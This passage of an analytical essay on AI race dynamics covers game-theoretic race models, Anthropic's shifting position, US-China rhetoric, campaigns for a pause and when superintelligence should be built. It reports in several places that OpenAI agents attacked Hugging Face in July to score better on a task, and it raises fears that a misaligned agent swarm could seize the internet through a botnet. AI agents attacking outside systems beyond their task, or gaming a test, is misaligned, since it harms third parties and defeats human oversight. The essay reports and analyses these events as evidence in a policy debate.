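| *C* = 400 | 50 / 0 | −72 / −88.5 | Always pause |

When *C* is 100, the race argument works for each developer separately. Both race and end up with 1.5 each on average, although each would have had 50 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 400, the argument fails even if the persistence premise is entirely true. A developer who knows that the rival will race should still pause, because joining the race would add more danger than the developer could hope to gain.

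In the intermediate case, *C* is 200. If the rival races, pausing cuts the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 20, but gives up 23.5 in expected gains, so racing is slightly better. If the rival pauses, pausing is better. Each developer's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If *q* is the chance that the rival will pause, pausing is worth 50*q* − 32(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 40*q* − 28.5(1 − *q*). Pausing is better when *q* is above 3.5/13.5, or about 26 per cent.

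A government will race if it sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival will pause, but will pause if it sees a 30 per cent chance. If both governments are convinced that a race is inevitable, their conviction causes one, and each can point to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. They lose 28.5 each on average, when they could have gained 50. The worse the disaster, the less trust each government needs in order to pause. It must be 79 per cent confident that the other will pause when *C* is 160, but only 10 per cent confident when *C* is 220.

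The result also depends on the chance of disaster. If the risks were a tenth as large (2 per cent with one racer and 3 per cent with two), racing would remain the best choice in every case until *C* reached 2,400. So two people can agree on how bad a disaster would be and how their rival will behave, and still disagree about whether to race because they differ on how likely AI is to go wrong. Much of the dispute over the race argument comes from this difference.

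In reality developers decide many times, and they can watch each other. If a developer could detect within days that its rival had resumed work, and then resume its own, the rival would gain very little by cheating. Inspection can therefore make a joint pause possible even when *C* is 100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic making a similar point, that a meaningful slowdown would need several laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The article treats these requirements as a reason why the race can't slow down, but they also show what would have to change for it to do so.

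### How much safety a racer gives up

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

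Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *seε*/*µ*. However, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has now added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is

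1 − *µ*/(*en*)

or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the chance is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If two teams halve their enmity, to 0.5, they take full precautions and the danger disappears.

More surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely if the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a leader with a small lead takes almost no precautions. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent at maximum enmity, and from zero to 42 per cent with enmity at 0.5, when they have this knowledge. Letting outsiders inspect AI companies need not have the same effect. The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, but they cannot make agreements or check each other's precautions. An inspector could confirm that a rival was keeping a safety agreement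 without revealing how good its models were.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that someone will build AI anyway, so their model can't be used to test that claim. In the model, every team builds, and a team with perfect safety only builds more slowly. They also give a disaster a payoff of zero, so a team that causes one loses only the success it might otherwise have had.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

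A model that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues published in May 2026, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allows for far greater losses. Two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose between racing and pausing. A country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a country that pauses and wins has none. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a disaster, *C*, is as large as a country believes it to be. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

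Each country has two thresholds. It should join a rival's pause if

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

and it should pause even while the rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

In these formulas, e is the base of natural logarithms, and *s* is the safety of a country that races, here 0.85. *L* is the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice. *B* is the boost a country gets from racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* stands for uncertainty. When the countries are level, the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1, each should join a pause if it thinks a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. It should pause alone only if it puts the figure at 8.9 or more. Between these values, each country should do what the other does, as when *C* is 200 in the worked example. Roussel and colleagues call this situation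 "Trust". They call it "Preemption" when both race and "Safe Harmony" when both pause.

A lead changes the result, which matters for the United States. A frontrunner with an 88 per cent chance of winning when both countries do the same thing should pause once *C* is above about 1.4, even if the laggard races. Pausing alone still leaves it a 62 per cent chance of winning and cuts the overall chance of disaster from 15 per cent to about 6 per cent. The laggard, however, keeps racing until *C* is above about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. Despite the name, the frontrunner is better off than it would be if both raced. A country that is well ahead therefore cannot justify racing just by showing that its rival will not stop.

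The paper's other main finding is that certainty encourages racing. Roussel and colleagues interpret *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They conclude that countries confident that it is possible have more reason to race, because speed is then more likely to decide the result. If *σ* rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while the countries are level, the threshold for joining a pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to 2.2. If Roussel and colleagues are right, people who convince governments that superintelligence is inevitable make a race more likely.

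The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion. One of the two countries always wins in this model, whatever the value of *σ*, so *σ* measures how much luck affects who wins. Adding a chance that nobody can build superintelligence would shrink the prize and the danger by the same proportion, so it would not change the choice between racing and pausing. Doubts about feasibility would discourage racing only if racing had a cost, such as the trillion dollars a country might spend on data centres. Racing does have such a cost, so these doubts may well discourage it in practice, but the model leaves that cost out.

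The model's "moratorium" is also closer to pacing than to a ban, because when both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely. And Roussel and colleagues have only modest evidence that governments increasingly fear a disaster. They cite opinion polls, the open letters of 2023, and the summits and safety institutes that followed. But in his January essay, Amodei described a swing in the other direction since 2024, with AI's opportunities driving many political decisions by 2025 and 2026. Two of the paper's authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their affiliation is relevant to judging the paper's more optimistic passages, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

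### Washington and Beijing

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump refused. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with that line and reported that it came in a rapid series of posts on Truth Social.

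The slogan is the most extreme form of the stakes premise, with the winner's advantage set at 1 and the possibility that nobody wins left out. Someone who thinks the chance of losing control of AI is tiny can reasonably ignore that possibility. But the slogan is no reason to think the chance is tiny, and Amodei had called for a slowdown because he had come to think the danger was greater.

Beijing did not welcome the proposal either. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the remark that it came from a "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint had some basis, since Amodei wanted to combine a slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports to China. But the objection was to the proposal's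 terms, so it doesn't show how China would respond to a slowdown that did not lock in an American lead.

Each government's statement gives the other a reason to believe the persistence premise. A Chinese official who hears that "whoever wins AI wins" will think the US is unlikely to pause, and an American official who reads the *Global Times* will think the same about China. Both statements are public rhetoric, though, and governments' private negotiating positions often differ from what they say in public. Later that month, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his November essay.

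In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why China isn't already trying to slow AI, when its government readily uses force against things it considers harmful and even censors video games. The Chinese government could stop its own laboratories if it wanted to, so the claim that China will build AI anyway depends on what its leaders believe, and beliefs can change. But they haven't stopped the laboratories, which suggests that, for now, they either consider a disaster unlikely or fear falling behind more than they fear a disaster.

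### Anthropic's changing premises

Amodei states his premises more fully than most chief executives, so readers can see which of them changed during 2026. In a January essay, he relied on the rivals and persistence premises and called the idea of stopping AI, "or even substantially slowing" it, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe was so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that its creation had been "probably inevitable" since the invention of the transistor, if not earlier. He argued that authoritarian countries would not stop, because the economic and military rewards were enormous and nobody could enforce an agreement.

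He made one exception that weakens the claim. Democracies, he suggested, could keep advanced chips and the machines that make them away from authoritarian countries, then "spend" the resulting lead on building AI more carefully. That could work only if the necessary computing power is hard to get, in which case AI does not emerge so spontaneously. A government that can slow its rivals for a few years does not have to treat their pace as fixed.

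Anthropic applied the rivals premise to itself when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching safeguards to the power of its AI models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition depends on how close the next company is rather than on how dangerous the model is, just as the leader's safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model depends on its lead over the second team. Such a rule is weak because it excuses the company from pausing when competition is fierce, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

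By September Amodei had revised the stakes premise. In terms of the worked example, he had raised his estimate of the chance of disaster. He wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to twelve months a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

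He had also changed his mind about how much researchers could gain from extra time. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine" for researchers.

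Amodei dropped the persistence premise for American companies but not for China. He now thought that companies in democratic countries could agree on limits and have external evaluators in each company check that it complied. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of the main competitors, responded favourably within days. Their responses were only statements, but they were evidence against the view that no rival would ever consider slowing down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei still opposed slowing down alone if Chinese laboratories were free to advance, and thought a full global pause unlikely because it would be extremely hard to verify.

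*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. This limit is too strict if ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese laboratories depend on American ones. Suppose each month of American delay also delays Chinese laboratories by half a month, because they have fewer new models to learn from. A seven-month lead would then allow a slowdown of fourteen months. If Chinese laboratories do not depend on American work at all, Amodei's limit holds exactly. The size of the possible slowdown therefore depends on how much Chinese laboratories rely on American ones, which researchers can try to measure.

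In November he went further in support of slowing AI development, but wrote that pausing it was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. Only the first concerns a race, and it is a reason why an American pause would be unwise rather than impossible. The other two would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. He added that if the company ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Anthropic can make that promise only if it is able to stop, so "infeasible" must mean that it could not get everyone else to stop too.

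Between January and November, then, he mainly changed his view of the danger and of what other American companies would agree to, while his view of China hardly changed. In a separate paper about the state of AI in 2028, Anthropic had written that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in developing and deploying the technology.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei about how much time is necessary. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume work only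 if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland wants to test the persistence premise, which Amodei takes as a starting point. The test would use up some of the American lead. How much again depends on how far China's progress relies on America's, and on how quickly American laboratories could start up again.

### Is "race" the right word?

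*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, argued that talk of a race could do harm even if no race was under way, because people who think they are in one have less patience for caution and for cooperation with the other side. It distinguished this harm from the dangers of an actual race, such as companies neglecting safety, and from the danger that the winner gains too much power.

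A defender of the race argument can reply that a description may be harmful and still be true. American and Chinese companies do compete, and they would notice this even if nobody called it a race. The worked example suggests that the strength of the criticism depends on *C*. If *C* is 100, talk makes no difference, because each side races even when it trusts the other. But if *C* is 200, a speech can start a race that neither side wanted if it convinces one government that the chance its rival is willing to pause is 20 per cent rather than 30.

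Later critics have mostly attacked the stakes premise. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it is supposed to lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI working in more factories, and a lead in September may be gone by October. Military power also depends on minerals, energy, engineers and factories, so a better model does not by itself produce a fleet of drones. The reply is that AI that can do research might soon improve all of these at once, and a small lead could then grow into a large one. That is possible, but the stakes premise then depends on whoever gets there first gaining a fast and lasting advantage. Coming second would matter much less if rivals could catch up within a year.

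Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. When Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that AI will obey the government that owns it. The contradiction is only partial, since Amodei could hold that either outcome is possible and both are bad, and he does mention that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks too. But the more likely AI is to escape control, the less it matters which country built it, and the weaker the stakes premise becomes.

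*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes the assumption that an authoritarian China would threaten other countries. It argues that authoritarianism describes how a state treats its own people, and Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. This is a fair objection to inferring foreign aggression from domestic repression alone. It is less effective against Amodei's worry in September that China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, because a government with overwhelming power may do things it never considered when it was weaker. That worry also applies to an American government with such power.

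Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more suspicious of the people who describe the race. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he writes, because technology follows money and regulation affects where the money goes. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages companies to take risks, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and preparing to go public. He thinks the industry should not be left to regulate itself. Domestic regulation can make the persistence premise false for American companies, since a law binds all of them at once, but not for Chinese ones, which is why arguments about pacing so often end up being about China.

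Racing might also bring about the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American projects before the advantage became permanent. He writes that China could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window". Amodei, according to The Indian Express, argued instead that a wider lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits. Which of them is right depends largely on whether Chinese leaders would expect a stronger United States to negotiate with them or impose its terms.

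## What advocates of restraint treat as inevitable, and what they do not

Advocates of restraint reject most claims of inevitability, but many accept a version of the effects claim. They think people can choose whether to build superintelligence, and that disaster is close to certain if anyone does. Some campaigners hold this view in a strong form and others hardly at all, so an objection that defeats one case for restraint may not apply to another.

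### Four calls for restraint

Bill Joy's April 2000 essay was about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared above all that their products could copy themselves, so that a single accident or attack might spread without limit. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought this might be enough to create a robot species that replaced humanity. He considered building defences but concluded that they would come too late or be as dangerous as the technologies themselves. The only option left was what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wrote alone and named no condition under which the work could resume.

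Joy believed that nobody could take back an idea once it had spread, but that people had a choice until then. He also saw that a ban is harder to verify the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work. This is a serious difficulty for AI because the same chips can train a medical model and a dangerous one. A founder of the magazine *Extropy* accused him, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, of joining a procession of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge, but this accusation does not address his argument about self-replication.

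The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was far more modest. It described a serious risk but did not treat the outcome as fixed. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not say what should happen if they failed, so the pause had no clear end. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that other research, and products already on the market, could continue. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart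 Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, come closest to treating the outcome as inevitable. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, and they want all development towards it to stop immediately, everywhere. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that any result short of an effective shutdown treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. But they intend the halt to be temporary. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they accept that a monitoring regime cannot last for ever, and suggest that making people smarter could help them solve alignment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*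 (2025), written by a team at their institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of training and stop dangerous research until adequate safeguards exist, which could take decades.

The signatories of the 22 October 2025 statement want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports the project. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the signatories Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The number of signatures later passed 134,000.

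Russell, who signed it, says it is only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, the actor Stephen Fry, says superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, nobody can ever meet the safety condition and the prohibition is permanent. But the organisers define superintelligence only as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. That definition does not imply that people could not control it, so Fry needs a separate argument for his claim.

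### What the companies' employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and oversight that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

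*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch-day list, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He reproduces a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were over-represented. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text. The list is good evidence of what many leading researchers fear, but it doesn't show what most employees think.

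The signatories treat the race as close to inevitable, but only while nobody has a way to slow everyone down together. They set no condition for using the tools for a joint slowdown, so people with very different views could sign. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

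Soares welcomed the statement but called it "softpedaling". He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence, but thought far fewer people would have signed a statement that included the word "stop". In *Book Review*, Alexander describes the same disagreement over the 2025 book. Incrementalists think moderate language keeps governments and companies listening, while Yudkowsky and Soares's side thinks the public is tired of hedging. Each side believes its own honest opinion is also the better publicity.

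### Grace's case against giving up

Katja Grace wrote in December 2022, before the campaigns of 2023 to 2026, that people around her who feared extinction from AI had spent about fifteen years on a plan to build a godlike AI that would be perfectly good. By her account, when that proved hard and someone suggested stopping the dangerous kind from being built, they dismissed the idea as delusional because it would require coordinating many people. She says they were enthusiastic about technical obstacles but gave up when the obstacles were political.

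One can defend the double standard because a small team might solve alignment by itself, while a halt needs the consent of people who disagree. But a slowdown that partly succeeds still gives people more time, whereas a partly aligned superintelligence might be no better than an unaligned one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, recommends asking first whether you would ideally want to pause, and only then how to do it, which avoids Grace's problem.

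One of the many reasons Grace had collected for dismissing a slowdown was that it would mean persuading an impossible number of people that AI is dangerous. She answered that strangers rarely needed much persuading, citing taxi drivers and her therapist. She added that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys already put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown.

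Events have supported the first half of this answer and undermined the second. Five months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority". They then spent three years racing to build stronger models. After years of argument, it seems to have taken an accident to slow any of them. Altman paused some of OpenAI's training only after the Hugging Face attack, and said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

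Others told Grace that coordinating the whole world was hopeless. She replied that people often coordinate without treaties. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand, for example, because they know it would do them no good. If AI is as dangerous as the pessimists believe, spreading accurate information might be enough. Her argument is less convincing now. The executives who signed in 2023 had the information but built AI anyway because, unlike with eating sand, they also expected enormous benefits if things went well.

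The researcher Steven Byrnes had warned that a campaign for regulation would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Grace answered that researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so caution is in their interest. The employees' statement is the best evidence so far that she was right, although its careful wording suggests that Byrnes had some reason to worry.

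Grace answered people who said a delay would only mean dying a few years later by pointing out that one extra year contains eight billion person-years, only a few of which have to go into useful work. Politics can also change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when the pandemic began. A better objection was that a limited delay might do more good later, when researchers have more advanced systems to study. Grace admitted that this could go either way. By 2026 the objection had become an argument for slowing down soon. Amodei made that argument, and an observer quoted by Mowshowitz says AI agents now help the best safety researchers so much that six more months "might decide how this goes".

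Her answer on ignorant regulators is her weakest. She argued that they don't need to understand AI, because slowing things down by accident is easy. But a clumsy law may slow medical software and careful companies while the most dangerous work moves elsewhere, which would slow the industry without making it safer.

### Does disaster have to be nearly certain?

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, as a result, the model's goals will differ from the intended ones in ways nobody notices until the system is too powerful to correct. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) calls loss of control the "default outcome" in their account.

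These premises support the conclusion that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, but that ignorance alone doesn't establish that extinction is nearly certain. If the argument for extinction has four steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only 66 per cent likely. To reach 95 per cent, every step would have to be almost 99 per cent likely. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that success is what requires every step to go right, while failure can happen in many ways. With four independent ways to fail, each with a 50 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding them all is only about 6 per cent. The disagreement is largely over which of these descriptions is right. Today's models mostly do what people ask, which favours the critics, but in July some of them attacked an outside company to score better on a test.

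In *More Was Possible*, a critical review, Collier complains that the book is full of "premises that aren't fully explained". Mowshowitz broadly accepts the argument, but wrote in his *Book Review* that he would still insert "probably" before "dies" in the book's title. The qualification about present techniques makes the outcome depend on when people build superintelligence and what they understand by then. Without it, a temporary halt would be pointless.

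Someone who thinks disaster unlikely can still want restraint, as Grace's simplest game shows. A player who builds AI loses 1, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a chance *p* that everyone loses 10 instead. If the other player holds back, a player who builds gains 9 − 20*p* on average, so building is better than holding back only if *p* is below 45 per cent. If the other player builds, a player who holds back loses 10 whatever happens, while one who builds loses 1 + 10*p* on average, so building is better until *p* reaches 90 per cent.

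Grace stresses that her numbers are invented, and a loss of 10 is very small for extinction. If the loss is 100 instead, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back once *p* is above about 8 per cent. If the rival builds, the threshold stays at 90 per cent, because one builder is enough to cause the disaster and a second adds no danger. So in this game, only stopping alone requires near-certainty of disaster. People who put the risk at 10 per cent already have good reason to want a halt that both sides observe.

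Grace also built a more detailed model in which safety work helps a rival too. In one version, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, your rival puts everything into speed, and half the value of your safety work spills over to the rival. Your best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though you are certain to lose the race, because a win by a half-safe rival is better than your own win without precautions. The result depends heavily on the spillover, which a secretive or careless rival might reduce to nothing.

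Other advocates would make a pause depend on evidence. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which countries would pause once government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Advocates can support such plans without predicting doom. However, the plans depend on tests that reveal the danger in time, and somebody has to decide which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous while companies have billions at stake.

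### How much coordination a halt needs

If any superintelligence would kill everyone, a halt is more attractive but also harder to achieve, because a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint. The agreement would therefore have to cover almost every project. If every government believed the danger was this great, each would have its own reason to comply. Governments that put the risk at 5 per cent would need inspections and penalties to make them comply, and some critics of the book reply that no treaty could achieve a halt without a world government.

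The proposed agreement led by the United States and China reduces the number of countries that have to act first, and large data centres are easier to find than small ones. But Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2022 that "GPUs", the chips used to train AI, "are everywhere" and that algorithms keep improving. He expected five others to have the ability to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining it. If he is right, limits on computing power must tighten as methods improve, and governments must police research as well as machines, which again raises Joy's problem of telling forbidden work from legitimate work.

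A permanent or decades-long halt therefore requires much more coordination than the word "treaty" suggests. Its supporters partly concede this. The team that drafted the agreement admits that the political will is missing, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges that states may prefer smaller steps that do not yet shut research down. A slowdown of a few years requires much less coordination, because a small project several years behind the leaders would not defeat it. Even a slowdown raises domestic legal problems, however. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the employees' statement, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

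### Would a pause store up computing power?

While companies pause the training of larger models, chipmakers may keep improving chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, companies could use all these improvements at once, and capabilities might advance more in a few months than they otherwise would have in years. Researchers often call this a compute overhang. Grace considered a similar objection, that fast progress now might be smoother, and therefore safer, than a delay followed by a leap.

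Suppose the available computing power doubles every year, and better methods halve the amount needed for a given result every year. Together, these would allow a model with twice the effective computing power after six months and about a thousand times as much after five years. On these invented figures, the objection is weak against the six-month pause proposed in 2023 but strong against a long halt that covers only training.

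Advocates can seek to limit the accumulation of computing power directly. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes reducing its supply by regulating production and trade. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A pause would also reduce demand for chips, although companies would still buy many to run existing models.

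Governments could also lift the limits gradually. If the stock of chips had grown 32-fold during a pause and the largest permitted training run then doubled every six months, companies would take two and a half years to use it all. This works only if governments can still enforce the limits after the pause. If an agreement collapsed in a crisis, every company could train at full scale immediately, and the larger stock of chips could also run far more AI systems that do research. The objection is therefore strongest against long pauses that end badly, and it gives advocates a reason to prefer an early, enforceable speed limit to a late emergency stop.

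### Restraint without catastrophe

Some arguments for restraint would still apply if engineers solved alignment. The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that decisions about replacing human beings "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Under the 2025 statement, the public could keep the ban on superintelligence in place even after scientists agreed that it was safe. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI likewise supports deciding the pace of progress through democratic processes, and notes that voters can't do so while companies withhold the relevant information.

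The Future of Life Institute's poll gives this position some support. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults wanted work on superhuman AI suspended until proven safe, or banned outright. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation, and the other 95 per cent includes everyone who was unsure or wanted only a few rules. Democratic consent can also favour speed. Americans elected a president who refuses to slow down, although state lawmakers asked companies to pace development together in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September.

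The argument from labour is older and doesn't depend on superintelligence. In 2023 the signatories asked whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". Amazon employees complained in AECJ's *AI Open Letter* that "AI is not going anywhere" had become a workplace mantra, and that their employer was investing in a future where it could discard them more easily. They also objected to AI's effect on the climate and its spread during a rise in authoritarianism. In their view, managers had made a choice and presented it to staff as inevitable. A pause in frontier research would help them only a little, because companies can cut jobs with the models they already have.

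People who fear concentrated power face a harder choice. They worry that a few companies could use advanced AI to dominate everyone else, so they have reason to resist even a perfectly obedient superintelligence. But a body that could stop all dangerous research would itself hold extraordinary power over computing and science, and opponents of the employees' statement quickly called any such arrangement international tyranny. Publishing inspection results and setting an expiry date would reduce that danger, though an expiry date is hard to combine with a halt that may have to last for decades.

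## When to build, if the date can be chosen

If companies and governments can speed up or delay superintelligence, they have to decide when it should arrive. Each year they wait, people lose the good it would have done that year, but researchers may be able to use the time to make a catastrophe less likely. Much of the dispute about timing is over how large the lost benefits and the reduction in risk would be.

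### What a year of delay costs

In his manifesto, Andreessen calls a death "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it and somebody kept that AI from existing.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, a year's delay would mean roughly that many more deaths. It would also prolong poverty. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, notes that Americans live about 50 times as well as people in the least developed countries, and that the poorest have the most to gain from a gamble on growth. Bostrom likewise thinks the old, the sick and the poor should want an early date, while people who are young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting. If a healthy thirty-year-old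 campaigns for a long pause, most of the harm from the delay would fall on other people.

The usual reply is that a catastrophe would kill the same patients, along with everyone else, and there would be no cures. On these figures, one percentage point of extinction risk equals about 82 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points, and this threshold is lower if AI would prevent only some deaths. The charge of murder does not help decide whether to delay, because it would apply at least as well to a developer whose haste killed everyone.

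### How long to wait

Suppose that success is worth 100 today and loses 1 per cent of its value with each year of delay. The chance of a catastrophe, which is worth nothing, is 20 per cent now and falls by a fifth each year. Building after *t* years is then worth, on average,

100 × 0.99ᵗ × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8ᵗ)

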